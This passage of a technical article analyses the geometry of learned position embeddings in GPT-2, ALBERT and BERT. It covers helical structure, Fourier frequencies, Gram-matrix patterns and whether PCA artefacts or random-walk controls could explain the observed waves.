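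Their data differ from the raw position table, however. They ran 128 passages of 1,024 tokens from old books through the model, took the residual stream in the middle layers, rescaled each vector to length 1, and averaged over passages and layers. Averaging removes most of what depends on particular words, but leaves the original position vectors and whatever the layers have computed from position. Nonlinear steps in that computation can add new frequencies to a simple wave. They also ran PCA without subtracting the mean, so one of the six directions may mostly reflect the average vector. The article names GPT-2 Large as its model but numbers the blocks from 0 to 11, which matches GPT-2 small (Large has 36 blocks), so it is unclear which model they used. In an appendix they repeated the plots without rescaling and without position 0, and the GPT-2 results looked nearly identical, as expected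 if most of the averaged vectors already had similar lengths.

### The first hundred positions

At the early end of GPT-2 small's coil, the points depart from the regular winding that the rest of the table follows, and an analyst could mistake them for noise. When Yedidia removed the first 100 rows and computed new principal components from the remaining 924, the irregularity disappeared.

He also ran PCA on the first 100 rows alone and got a different three-dimensional subspace, so the early vectors lie partly in directions outside those of the main coil. In OpenAI's models, the first few rows are also especially far apart.

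A strict helix rules this out, because each step has the same length:

|p(t + 1) − p(t)|² = 2R²(1 − cos ω) + h²

If the step from position 3 to position 4 is much longer than the step from 503 to 504, no single rotation and translation can produce both steps. The shift identity can hold approximately over most of the table but fail at its beginning.

The two-layer model has a related irregularity. The lengths of its position vectors start high, fall over the early positions and then level off. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* raises the possibility that training treats early positions differently, perhaps because they occur more often. When every training sequence fills the whole context, each row occurs equally often. But because of the causal mask, row t can affect only the predictions at position t and later. In a 1,024-token sequence, row 5 can affect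 1,018 predictions and row 1,000 only 23, so early rows receive a training signal from more predictions. The number of predictions falls by one at each position, with no sudden change near position 100, so it cannot by itself explain why the fraying stops there.

### Positions 0 and 1,023

The first and last rows lie off the curve. ALBERT base v2 has the same pair of outliers, at positions 0 and 511, which Wennberg and Henter attribute to the input format. ALBERT's inputs always begin with a special token, CLS, and end with another, SEP. Because position 0 always holds CLS, adding any vector v to p₀ and subtracting it from the embedding of CLS leaves their sum unchanged, just as with the shared offset in GPT-2's two tables. The training loss is therefore the same however the sum is divided, and Wennberg and Henter call the two end vectors largely arbitrary. The argument holds for position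 0, because CLS occurs nowhere else, but it is weaker for position 511. When an input consists of two passages, SEP also stands between them, and subtracting v from its embedding would change the sum there. Row 511 is therefore not arbitrary in the same exact sense, but it is never added to the embedding of an ordinary word, so it can lie off the circle with little harm to the model.

GPT-2's last row has a different explanation. As the previous section noted, the row has no effect on the training loss, whatever token is at that position. In the two-layer model, the vector for position 1,023 lies close to the origin of the plot, as expected for an untrained row.

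For GPT-2's first row, the fixed-token explanation would require every training sequence to start with the same token. Researchers often put GPT-2's end-of-text token at the start of a prompt, partly because their software does so by default. According to *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, the widely used analysis library TransformerLens adds a start token by default even for models trained without one. The stated reason is that attention heads tend to use position 0 as a resting state. The token in these prompts is therefore not evidence of which token was at position 0 when GPT-2 was trained.

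*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* tests this more directly in GPT-2 small. It measures the attention from tokens in the second half of a text to position 0, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11. In 300 samples of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long, the average weight was 0.563. Setting the token embedding at position 0 to zero barely changed the average (0.561), but replacing the position vector there with the one for position 1 reduced it to 0.017.

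In GPT-2 small, row 0 alone carries practically the whole signal that attracts attention, so its value is not arbitrary in Wennberg and Henter's sense. If it were, the signal could be divided in any way between the row and a fixed token embedding, and removing the token should normally disturb it. The explanation for ALBERT therefore does not apply to GPT-2 small.

The same experiments suggest why row 0 lies off the curve. The first layer's feed-forward block, which hardly responds to the main position directions, turns row 0 into a vector with very large values in a few coordinates, and later layers depend on that output. Attention to position 0 fell to 0.035 when the researchers swapped the processed signals of positions 0 and 1 after the first feed-forward block, but stayed at 0.557 when they swapped only the raw position vectors at the same point. Row 0 is the only row that has to trigger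 this response, so there is little reason to expect it to follow the pattern of its neighbours.

Position 0 would be unusual even without a special row in the position table, because under a causal mask the token there can attend only to itself. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces large language models' attention to position 0 back to a circuit in two blocks. It finds that this behaviour arises from the structure of causal attention and does not depend on particular content. Models without a position table can therefore develop it too, so GPT-2's unusual first row is only one way of marking position 0.

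### Waves closer to triangles than sines

The individual columns of GPT-2's position embedding table don't follow sine waves exactly. Scherlis thought some looked more like triangle waves, which rise and fall in straight lines between sharp peaks. If the position vectors traced a true helix, every column would be a smooth sine wave with at most a slope added.

A Fourier analysis would show one dominant frequency whether the columns were triangle waves or sine waves. A triangle wave is the sum of a sine wave at its basic frequency and weaker sine waves at odd multiples of that frequency. Their amplitudes fall with the square of the multiple, so the wave at three times the basic frequency has 1/9 of the basic wave's amplitude and 1/81 of its variance. The basic wave accounts for 98.6% of the triangle wave's variance.

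The geometry changes more. Plotting a triangle wave against a copy of itself shifted by a quarter period draws a square standing on one corner instead of a circle. The corners are at distance 1 from the centre and the middles of the sides at distance 0.71, so these vectors vary in length even without an axis. A quarter turn still maps the square onto itself, but smaller rotations do not, so the shift identity holds only approximately. A typical point deviates from the best-fitting steady rotation by about 12% of its distance from the centre. If the faster waves each turned in their own plane, the general form would cover them and the identity would be exact again.

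The columns also have a fine jitter on top of their waves. It could be noise left over from training or a small signal that some attention head uses. In his notes, Scherlis proposed smoothing the jitter away and measuring the change in GPT-2's loss, which would help distinguish the two.

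## Which frequencies appear and what each one distinguishes

The speeds and radii of the rotations that make up the curve determine which positions get similar vectors. In ALBERT base v2, the main rotations make 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over the 512 positions. There seems to be no such published list for GPT-2's position embeddings, although partial measurements suggest that low frequencies dominate them.

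### Reading frequencies off a table

The usual method applies PCA first and the Fourier transform second. PCA yields perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂ and so on. The score of position t on component j is

zⱼ(t) = (pₜ − p̄) · uⱼ

where p̄ is the average row. In ALBERT, each component gives 512 scores, one per position, which form a signal running along the text. The magnitude of frequency k in that signal is

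|Zⱼ(k)| = √(C² + S²)

where C and S are the cosine and sine sums of the discrete Fourier transform, taken over the scores. A single sharp peak means that the component is close to a pure wave.

A rotation requires two components that peak at the same frequency, have about the same variance and are a quarter of a period out of step, like a sine and a cosine. Suppose a table consists of a rotation of radius 3 that makes one turn and a rotation of radius 2 that makes five. Each coordinate of a rotation with radius a has variance a²/2, so the four components have variances of 4.5, 4.5, 2 and 2. PCA sorts components by variance, so the two components of each rotation end up next to each other. If the radii were equal, all four variances would be equal, and PCA could return components that mix the two rotations and have two frequency peaks each.

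Wennberg and Henter applied this method to ALBERT in 2024. In all four v2 models, the first ten components are smooth oscillations that come in pairs of similar frequency, though the frequencies and their order differ from model to model. For ALBERT base v2 they report these peaks:

| Turns over 512 positions | Period in tokens | Angle per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0.7° |
| 5 | 102 | 3.5° |
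| 15 | 34 | 10.5° |
| 49 | 10.4 | 34.5° |

The four peaks are given as examples. Four pairs account for only eight of the ten components, so there is probably at least one more rotation.

The published spectrum adds up magnitudes instead of their squares, so the heights of its peaks understate how much the rotations differ in variance. A component with a hundredth of another's variance adds about a tenth as much to the plot. The explained variances are a better guide to these differences. In ALBERT base v2, the top three components hold on average about 15% of the variance each, and components six to ten about 7% each, so the rotations differ in radius, but not by much.

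The transform measures only whole numbers of turns, so a wave that makes 0.9 turns shows up mainly at k = 1. This rounding makes the periods of slow waves less certain than those of fast ones. The values nearest to one turn, 0.5 to 1.5, correspond to periods from 341 to 1,024 tokens, while those nearest to 49 turns correspond to periods from 10.3 to 10.6 tokens. The true frequencies in ALBERT probably aren't whole numbers of turns, since the slowest rotation stops a little short of a full turn.

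### What is known about GPT-2's frequencies

The strongest singular vectors of GPT-2 small's position table are roughly sinusoids of different frequencies when plotted against position. The embeddings therefore rotate at more than one speed, as the general form of the helix allows.

Measurements are available only for a set of vectors related to the position embeddings. These are obtained by averaging a model's internal vectors over many texts, separately at each position, and subtracting the overall average, which leaves the part that depends on position alone. A cosine transform splits this part into waves that complete half a cycle over the sequence, one cycle, one and a half cycles, and so on. The low-frequency share is the percentage that falls within the first K waves. In a test on out-of-distribution inputs, this share was 95.4% for GPT-2 at K = 3 and 99.7% at K = 10, compared with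 70.2% for BERT at K = 10.

The first three cosine waves make at most one and a half turns over the sequence, and the first ten make at most five. In a sequence of 512 tokens, their shortest periods are therefore about 341 and 102 tokens. If the main waves in GPT-2's raw table also had periods of at least 341 tokens, they would make at most about three turns over all 1,024 positions. This estimate is rough because the averaged vectors also contain whatever the layers have computed from position.

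A curve can have most of its variance at low frequencies without turning, as the toy line did in the Fourier transform. In the cosine transform, the first wave alone holds 98.6% of a straight line's variance, so GPT-2's low-frequency share of 95.4% would be compatible with a line. The evidence that GPT-2's curve turns comes from the plots of its components and the similarities between its rows.

### From frequencies to similarities

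The inner products between position vectors follow directly from the frequencies. Suppose that the vectors consist of rotations with radii aₖ and angles per token ωₖ, each in its own plane, and leave aside the drift and the constant vector. In one of these planes, positions s and t have the coordinates (aₖ cos ωₖs, aₖ sin ωₖs) and (aₖ cos ωₖt, aₖ sin ωₖt). Their inner product is

aₖ² (cos ωₖs · cos ωₖt + sin ωₖs · sin ωₖt) = aₖ² cos ωₖ(s − t)

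The planes are perpendicular, so the contributions simply add up:

p(s) · p(t) = Σₖ aₖ² cos ωₖ(s − t)

The dot product of the vectors at positions s and t depends only on the distance s − t, as in the fixed encoding, where every radius is 1. Every vector has squared length Σₖ aₖ², and dividing the dot product by this gives the cosine similarity, which is a weighted average of cosines. If each wave completes a whole number of turns, the weight of each frequency equals the share of the variance that its pair of components explains. The squared radii aₖ² at each frequency thus determine the explained variances, the Fourier spectrum and the pattern of the Gram matrix.

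The table below applies the formula to ALBERT's four reported frequencies, with equal radii for simplicity.

| Distance in tokens | 1 turn | 5 turns | 15 turns | 49 turns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.61 | −0.99 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.27 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 34 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.35 |
| 102 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

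Neighbouring positions have very similar embeddings because all the cosines equal 1 at distance zero. As the distance grows, the similarity falls, at first because of the fast wave, and it rises again where one or more waves complete a full turn. It is higher at a distance of 10 tokens than at 5, and higher at 102 than at 34.

In the Gram matrix, all pairs at one distance lie on one diagonal, so each rise in similarity appears as a bright stripe parallel to the main diagonal. If one rotation dominates the table, the stripes are evenly spaced, one period apart. Luo and Love averaged the cosine similarities in GPT-2's tables over all pairs at each distance and obtained a smooth, periodic curve. The spacing of its peaks gives the period of the dominant wave, so anyone with the weights could quickly compute at least the main frequency, which the literature does not list. Luo and Love find the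 oscillations puzzling and suggest that they may help to distinguish positions, especially distant ones. The formula implies that any table with a few dominant frequencies must have such oscillations, but it does not explain why training produces only a few.

### Why the components have to come in pairs

Wennberg and Henter rebuilt the Gram matrix of ALBERT base v2 from its top 1, 2, 6 and 10 principal components. The diagonal pattern of the full matrix emerged after only a few. The trigonometry shows why one component is not enough. If the component is a cosine, its contribution to the inner product is

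a² cos ωs · cos ωt = (a²/2) [cos ω(s − t) + cos ω(s + t)]

The term in s + t depends on where the pair of positions lies, and it produces a second set of stripes that cross the diagonals at right angles. The sine component contributes

a² sin ωs · sin ωt = (a²/2) [cos ω(s − t) − cos ω(s + t)]

Adding the two components cancels the crossing stripes and leaves a pattern that depends only on distance. Each further pair adds another cosine and narrows the ridge along the main diagonal. The first ten components hold practically all the variance in this model, so the matrix rebuilt from them must closely match the full one.

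Researchers knew of the pattern before they knew its frequencies. In *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Wennberg and Henter (2021) plotted the Gram matrices of the position embeddings in BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, a relative of BERT that learns to spot replaced words. They did not include GPT-2. A Toeplitz matrix is constant along each diagonal, and the matrices for all these models had some of this structure. It was much clearer in RoBERTa and ELECTRA than in BERT, where it was mostly confined to the first 128 positions. In the cased BERT models, the rows for the last 128 positions showed no pattern, which suggests that training had hardly changed them.

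To measure the regularity, Wennberg and Henter replaced each entry of the Gram matrix with the value from the best-fitting Toeplitz matrix and computed

R² = 1 − RSS / TSS

RSS is the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices, and TSS is the sum of the squared deviations of the entries from their overall average. The best-fitting Toeplitz matrix replaces each entry with the average of its diagonal. A perfect set of rotations has an R² of 1. The ALBERT v2 models, which trained for longer than the v1 models, had higher R² and did better on language tasks. Longer training could have caused both improvements separately, so the correlation does not show that the regularity helps.

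Only R² values close to 1 are very informative about the shape of the curve. Position vectors spaced evenly along a long straight line centred on zero would have an R² of 0.73, even though the entries on the main diagonal of their Gram matrix range from zero to the largest value in the matrix. A line would less easily produce the stripes visible in the plots.

BERT's similarities differ at long range. In Wang and Chen's cosine-similarity plots, each BERT position vector resembles those of nearby positions, but there is no recognisable pattern farther away. A broad mixture of frequencies would produce this result, because the cosines all equal 1 at distance zero but go out of phase as the distance grows and then largely cancel. BERT's lower share of slow waves is consistent with this explanation, although the break at position 128 and noise in little-trained rows would also spread its spectrum.

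In the extreme case, the spectrum is flat, meaning that all frequencies are equally present. One-hot vectors, which *Improving Transformers using Faithful Positional Encoding* (2024) discusses, have this spectrum. They mark position t with a 1 in entry t and zeros everywhere else. The inner product of any two different positions is zero, so every position is perfectly distinct, but the vectors don't show that position 7 is nearer to 8 than to 500. Using fewer and slower waves makes the vectors of neighbouring positions more alike.

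### What slow and fast waves resolve

A fast wave locates a token more precisely than a slow one, but it repeats the same angle at many positions, so only the slow wave gives the token's rough location without ambiguity. If a later step in ALBERT can recover each rotation's angle to within 10°, the error is 14 tokens on the slowest wave and 0.3 tokens on the wave with 49 turns. However, the 49-turn wave returns to the same angle 48 more times in the table.

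Combining the waves gives both range and precision. The slowest wave narrows the position to a stretch of about 28 tokens. The wave with five turns repeats every 102 tokens, so only one of its candidate positions lies in that stretch, and it reduces the error to about 3 tokens. In the same way, the next wave, with a period of 34 tokens, reduces the error to just under one token, and the fastest wave fixes the exact position.

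The fast waves also do most to keep neighbouring vectors apart. The squared distance between two position vectors d tokens apart is

|p(t + d) − p(t)|² = 2 Σₖ aₖ² (1 − cos ωₖd)

If the waves have equal radii, the one with 49 turns accounts for about 90% of the squared distance between adjacent ALBERT positions, and the one with a single turn accounts for less than 0.1%. Over long distances, the slowest wave matters most because it is the only one that distinguishes two positions by itself. A small, fast component can separate neighbouring positions better than a large, slow one, so explained variance is a poor measure of how much a component helps distinguish them.

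The components run from coarse to fine like the digits of a written number, but their frequencies do not support a literal reading of Wennberg and Henter's suggestion that each component works like a binary digit. The binary digits of the numbers 0 to 511 have periods of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, each double the last. ALBERT's frequencies increase by factors of 5, 3 and about 3.3 from one wave to the next, and the fastest reported wave has a period of 10 tokens instead of 2. The components also come in sine and cosine pairs, so ten of them supply only five frequencies. Each pair gives an angle, which can take many distinguishable values rather than a binary digit's two.

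Binary notation also lacks the property that makes the learned tables regular, which is that the similarity between two positions depends on the distance between them. In nine binary digits, 255 is 011111111 and 256 is 100000000. These neighbours differ in every digit, while 0 and 256 differ in only one. Rotations change gradually from one position to the next, so the clock hands of the fixed encoding are a better comparison. The near match between ten components and nine digits may well be a coincidence.

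### The evenly weighted ladder of the fixed encoding

The fixed sinusoidal encoding also combines slow and fast waves, but it uses hundreds of them and gives each the same radius. Their periods increase by a constant ratio, and half are longer than 628 tokens, so those waves do not complete a turn within 512 positions. In ALBERT base v2, the variance of the position embeddings is concentrated in a handful of waves, each of which completes nearly one turn or more.

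*Improving Transformers using Faithful Positional Encoding* describes the fixed encoding as having a strong low-pass property, meaning that its frequencies cluster near zero. The paper compares the frequencies of a 256-column encoding with those of a Fourier transform over 256 points. Of the encoding's 128 frequencies, 66 are closer to zero than to the transform's lowest nonzero frequency. Slow waves dominate the fixed encoding because there are many of them, whereas they dominate the learned tables because a few have large radii.

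The many slow waves of the fixed encoding are also partly redundant, because two waves that each cover only a small part of a turn over 512 positions look almost the same. Wennberg and Henter note that the fixed sinusoids are not perpendicular to one another as functions of position, whereas the scores on different principal components always are.

With equal radii and the fixed frequencies, the formula gives a cosine similarity of about 0.97 for neighbouring tokens, 0.68 for tokens 10 apart, 0.44 at 100 and 0.26 at 500. The curve mostly declines, with small ripples, because the waves are spread so evenly that no single one dominates. GPT-2's curve swings much more widely. Luo and Love describe the decline as the purpose of the fixed design and the ripples as a by-product.

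The cosine sum proves that inner products in the fixed encoding depend only on the distance between positions, which is only approximately true of the learned tables. Wennberg and Henter contradict this when they write that the fixed encoding has weak inner products away from the main diagonal, and that this suggests it lacks the pattern found in learned tables. Weak values can still be constant along each diagonal. The fixed encoding differs from the learned tables in lacking their strong oscillation.

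### How well position and order can be decoded

In 2020, Wang and Chen tested whether linear regression could predict a position number from the 768 entries of its position vector. They cut GPT-2's position embedding table to 512 rows for a fair comparison with BERT and RoBERTa. They used five-fold cross-validation, which fits the regression on four fifths of the rows and tests it on the remaining fifth, in rotation. In a separate test, they used logistic regression to predict which of two position vectors came first.

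| Position table | Mean error in position (tokens) | Wrong decisions about order |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| Fixed sinusoidal | 0.0 | 5.08% |

Wang and Chen conclude that BERT and RoBERTa do not learn absolute positions, BERT least of all. They suggest that precise positions matter less to a model that fills a gap using the words on both sides, because it may need only nearby context. Their conclusion is too strong. Always guessing the middle of the table would give a mean error of 128 tokens, and random guessing would get half the order decisions wrong. Even BERT's table gives better results than these, so it contains a good deal of information about both absolute position and order.

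The position test uses a linear readout, which adds up the entries with fixed weights, so it works best when that sum can rise steadily with position. Waves that complete whole turns approximate a steady rise poorly. A perfect rotation with one turn accounts for at most 61% of the variance in the position number, and adding rotations with 5, 15 and 49 turns raises this to only 64%, even though the four together identify every position exactly. The fixed encoding does well because its slowest waves turn by only about 3° over 512 tokens and are nearly straight lines. GPT-2's low error suggests that its table also contains something close to a steady rise over the rows tested, such as a drift or part of a slow turn.

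Smoothness also affects the test error. Each regression had 768 weights and about 410 training rows, so it could fit those rows exactly. The error on a held-out row then depends mainly on whether that row follows the trend of the others. Noise in BERT's rows and the break at position 128 both disrupt this trend. Wang and Chen also tried more flexible, nonlinear readouts, but these overfitted and did worse.

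They call GPT-2's lead over the fixed encoding in the order test surprising. The position test shows that this lead cannot come from information missing in the fixed encoding. If a linear readout recovers every position without error, subtracting one position's readout from the other's gives the order of any pair, and a logistic regression on the two vectors could learn that rule. The regression's 5% error on the fixed encoding must therefore come from the fitting, probably because the slowest waves change so little from one position to the next that the regression would need very large weights to use them. Order seems easier to extract from GPT-2's table.

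Wang and Chen then checked whether these differences matter for a language task. They trained small one-layer transformers to classify texts from six datasets, starting each from a different position table. The average accuracy was 78.0% with a random table, 78.7% with BERT's, 78.9% with RoBERTa's, 79.7% with GPT-2's and 79.8% with the fixed encoding. GPT-2's table and the fixed encoding outperformed the BERT and RoBERTa tables by more as sentences got longer. The choice of table made no significant difference in the two datasets with the shortest texts, which average 10 and 3 words.

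## Whether principal component analysis produces the waves by itself

Much of the evidence for rotations in the position tables comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which returns sine-like components for almost any smoothly changing sequence, even one that doesn't oscillate. A coil in a PCA plot could therefore be a by-product of the method. Ruling this out requires showing that a learned table differs from smooth noise. On the published evidence, ALBERT's table clearly differs, GPT-2's differs in some respects, and BERT's is hard to distinguish from smooth noise.

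### Why smooth data have wave-shaped components

Time-series analysts have long known of this effect, and in population genetics it cast doubt on famous maps by Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues, who had applied PCA to human gene frequencies, plotted each component across a continent, and interpreted the gradients and waves as traces of ancient migrations. In the supplement to their article on these maps, Novembre and Stephens (2008) simulated populations on a square grid with the same constant rate of migration everywhere. In ten independent runs, the first component was always a gradient across the grid, and the second was a gradient at right angles to it. The third was typically saddle-shaped and the fourth a mound or a bowl. Such patterns can therefore appear without any special migration event.

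The waves come from the matrix of similarities between populations. If the populations sit at regular intervals along a line and their similarity depends only on distance, the matrix is Toeplitz, and the eigenvectors of any large Toeplitz matrix are close to sinusoids. If the populations sit around a ring, the matrix is circulant: each row is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. Its eigenvectors are exactly the sines and cosines of the discrete Fourier transform.

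The same mathematics applies to position tables, because the scores of the rows on the principal components are, apart from scale, the eigenvectors of the centred Gram matrix. If the similarity between rows depends on their distance, the components must be nearly sinusoidal. ALBERT's regular Gram matrix and its wave-shaped components are therefore one finding. Given enough rotations, the general form of the helix can reproduce any similarities that depend only on distance, so the important question is whether most of the variance is in a few frequencies or spread over all of them.

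A blog post by Konstantin (2012) demonstrates the ring case. It takes one vector of 250 entries, made of 50 random values repeated five times each, and makes 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount, with entries pushed past the end wrapping around to the start. PCA of the copies returns sine and cosine waves, although the original vector is noise.

Neuroscientists face the same problem with recordings of brain activity. Shinn (2023) calls the result "phantom oscillations". In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that smoothness in time or space is enough to produce oscillating components, and so are brief signals that start at different times. They add that very different datasets can have similar components because they share the same slow variation. Even jPCA, a method that looks specifically for rotation,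 has found rotations in data that contained none.

### The components of a random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated the components of a sequence that has no oscillation built into it. In a random walk, each point is the previous point plus a random step:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

The steps ξₜ are independent and average zero. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, they are also nearly perpendicular to one another. Let X be the table of points and S the matrix that subtracts each row from the next, so that SX is the table of steps. If the steps are perpendicular and have length 1, then

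XXᵀ = (SᵀS)⁻¹

Apart from one corner, the matrix SᵀS has 2 along its diagonal and −1 on either side. For a walk of n steps, its eigenvectors approach the cosines cos(πkt/n), with eigenvalues of 2[1 − cos(πk/n)], or about (πk/n)² when k is small. Inverting the matrix keeps the eigenvectors and inverts the eigenvalues, so component k has a variance proportional to 1/k². The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, which gives the share of the variance:

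share of component k = 6 / (π²k²)

Component k follows a cosine that makes k/2 turns over the whole walk.

| Component | Turns | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 15.2% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8% | 86.5% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.6% | 94.2% |

In a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the components generally differed from these cosines by less than the width of the plotted line. GPT-2 small's table has far fewer dimensions relative to its number of positions, with 768 columns for 1,024 rows. But Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also simulated 1,000 steps in 1,000 dimensions, with steps that favoured some directions over others, and obtained noisier versions of the same curves.

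A random walk thus has about 83% of its variance in its first three components, compared with 90% for GPT-2 small. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein give a formula for smoother walks with momentum, in which each step keeps a fixed fraction of the previous step and adds fresh noise. By their formula, a walk of 1,024 steps with a fraction of 0.97 has about 89% of its variance in the first three components, so GPT-2's 90% is not evidence of a helix.

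The shape of the plot can also mislead, because the first three components of a random walk look like a short piece of a helix. They are proportional to cos θ, ½ cos 2θ and ⅓ cos 3θ, where θ = πt/n runs from 0 to π. The first two draw a parabola, since cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1. In three dimensions, the curve travels from one end of the first axis to the other, winding around it slightly more than once. Adding a constant drift to the walk makes the axis more prominent, because the first component then follows the drift while the others behave like a walk without it.

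Equal vector lengths and similarity that depends on the distance between positions do not rule out noise either. In a mean-reverting walk (an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process), a pull towards the centre shrinks each point by a factor of 1 − α before the next step. With many dimensions, the walk settles at a distance of about 1/√(α(2 − α)) step lengths from the centre and wanders over a sphere of that radius. The similarity between two points shrinks by the factor 1 − α for each step between them, so the walk's Gram matrix is close to Toeplitz.

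A walk of this kind matches BERT's explained variances well. With 512 positions and α set to about 0.045, similarity falls to about 36% over 22 positions, and the top 3, 5 and 10 components hold about 25%, 37% and 58% of the variance. Wennberg and Henter report 25%, 38% and 62% for BERT base uncased. The calculation matches these three figures by adjusting only α. The explained variances therefore give no reason to assume that BERT's table is more regular than noise around a smooth trend, although the match does not prove that this is what the table is.

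### Four tests on the published tables

Four properties would help to distinguish a helix from smooth noise without fitting a curve to the table.

| Property | Random walk | GPT-2 small | ALBERT base v2 | BERT base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading components form pairs with one frequency and similar variance | No | No published test | Yes | No published test |
| Leading components make several full turns | No | Likely, but no published count | Yes | No published test |
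| Single columns oscillate before any PCA | Irregularly | Yes, judged by eye | No published test | No published test |
| Similarity falls and rises again with distance | No | Yes | Yes, given its frequencies | No |

The leading components of a random walk do not pair up, because the first has four times the variance of the second and half its frequency. ALBERT's components come in pairs, but this alone is not decisive, because a walk's later components are hard to distinguish from pairs (the ninth and tenth make 4.5 and 5 turns and differ in variance by only 23%), and Konstantin's shifted noise has true pairs.

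The number of turns is the strongest evidence that principal component analysis does not produce ALBERT's waves by itself. In a random walk, a wave that makes 49 turns would be component 98 and hold about 0.006% of the variance. In ALBERT base v2, such a wave is among the leading components, and even components six to ten average about 7% each, roughly a thousand times as much. Smooth noise also contains every slow wave in turn, with gradually declining variance, whereas ALBERT's reported peaks skip most of them. ALBERT's first three components hold only 44% of the variance, far less than a walk's, but its first ten hold practically all of it. Its variance is therefore nearly flat across the first components and then drops abruptly, while a walk's declines slowly.

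The number of turns is less conclusive for GPT-2. A random walk winds around its first axis slightly more than once, so a coil with a turn and a half could easily be an artefact, while one with three or four clear turns would be hard to explain that way. GPT-2's low-frequency share of 95.4% is also inconclusive. A random walk's share is 83%, but a walk with momentum could easily reach 95.4%.

Waves in the raw columns are better evidence, because PCA can't have produced them. Each column of a random walk is a one-dimensional random walk, which drifts and reverses at irregular intervals. Scherlis's plots of GPT-2 small show roughly sinusoidal columns instead. However, one or two slow swings of a noisy curve can look like a sine wave. A proper test would compare the spectrum of each active column with spectra from simulated walks of the same smoothness, but there seems to be no such test in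 the literature.

GPT-2's best result is on similarity, which again requires no PCA. For a centred random walk, the average inner product of two points separated by a fraction u of the walk is proportional to

1/6 − 2u/3 + u²/3

This keeps falling, from 1/6 at u = 0 to −1/6 at u = 1. In a mean-reverting walk, similarity disappears within a certain distance and does not return, apart from chance fluctuations. But in Luo and Love's plots, the average similarity in GPT-2's tables rises and falls periodically. A smooth random curve in only a few dimensions could pass close to its earlier points by chance, but it would be unlikely to produce evenly spaced peaks in similarity.

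Luo and Love ask whether the oscillations are artefacts of training. Artefacts of this kind would exist in the weights, so they would not be a product of PCA, though they might not help the model. BERT's table has no such peaks, and its similarities fade with distance as in a mean-reverting walk.

### Untrained and shuffled tables

An untrained table is the simplest control. It corresponds to a mean-reverting walk with α = 1, so no component is smooth. Luo and Love compare a randomly initialised GPT-2 with models of the same size that they trained on neuroscience articles. In the trained tables, similarity declines weakly up to a distance of about 450 tokens, dips below zero and then returns to zero. Training therefore created some structure, but this single swing is much weaker evidence of rotation than the repeated peaks in OpenAI's models.

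Another possible control is to shuffle the rows of a trained table. This would not change the explained variances, since PᵀP does not depend on row order. A shuffled GPT-2 table would still have about 90% of its variance in three components, so that figure contains no information about row order. Shuffling would, however, remove the waves in the component scores and the diagonals of the Gram matrix.

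Comparing a learned table with an untrained one, or shuffling it, can show that the table changes smoothly with position but not that it rotates. A random walk would also differ from an untrained table and lose its waves when shuffled. Wennberg and Henter compare position vectors with token embeddings and with the fixed sinusoidal encoding, but neither is a model of smooth noise.

A more demanding control would shuffle the steps between successive position vectors instead of the rows, then add the steps up again, starting from the first vector. The new table would have the same steps and the same start and end points, but no steady turning. If GPT-2's coil and similarity peaks disappeared in many such tables, the sizes of the steps alone could not explain them. No such experiment appears to have been published for a learned position table.

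### Predicting positions left out of the fit

A fitted curve can also be tested on points left out of the fit. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* fits a helix with a period of 100 to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 99, except those ending in 3. It then projects the vectors for the omitted numbers into the space of the helix. Each lands roughly where the curve predicts. For example, 93 falls between 89 and 95. The paper calls this a test of continuity and takes the result as evidence that the numbers lie on a curved surface or line.

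Continuity is a weaker property than rotation. In any smooth sequence, point 93 lies near points 92 and 94, so a random walk with small steps would probably also pass a test of continuity. Wang and Chen's regression on GPT-2's table has the same limitation, since the published result does not show how well it would do far from its training rows.

The paper's other controls are more informative because they test whether GPT-J can use the fitted curve. In this experiment, GPT-J is run on a sum, the vector for the first number is replaced with the one the helix predicts for a different number, and the rise in the score of the new correct answer is measured. At the best layer, the score rose by 7.21 with the helix, 8.34 with the real vector, and 3.09 with a polynomial that had the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula is not flexible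 enough to fit arbitrary data. The helix also kept its advantage when it was fitted to 80% of the numbers and tested on the other 20%. For integer division by 5, however, the helix and the polynomial did equally well, at 4.55 each.

The polynomial is a useful alternative to test because it can follow a slow, smooth curve without containing any waves. The same comparison on GPT-2 would replace the position table with a fitted helix, then with a polynomial of equal size, and measure the model's loss each time. There appears to be no published comparison of this kind, and no published test that fits a helix to GPT-2's, ALBERT's or BERT's table and checks the fit on held-out positions.

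Such a test would have to leave out a long block of consecutive positions, preferably more than one full turn. For example, one could fit the helix to rows 100 to 699 of GPT-2's table and use it to predict rows 700 to 1,022. If the table turns at a steady rate, the predicted vectors should stay close to the real ones throughout the block. With a random walk, the typical error of any such prediction would grow with the square root of the distance from the last fitted row.

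## How consistent the structure is across models, sizes and training data

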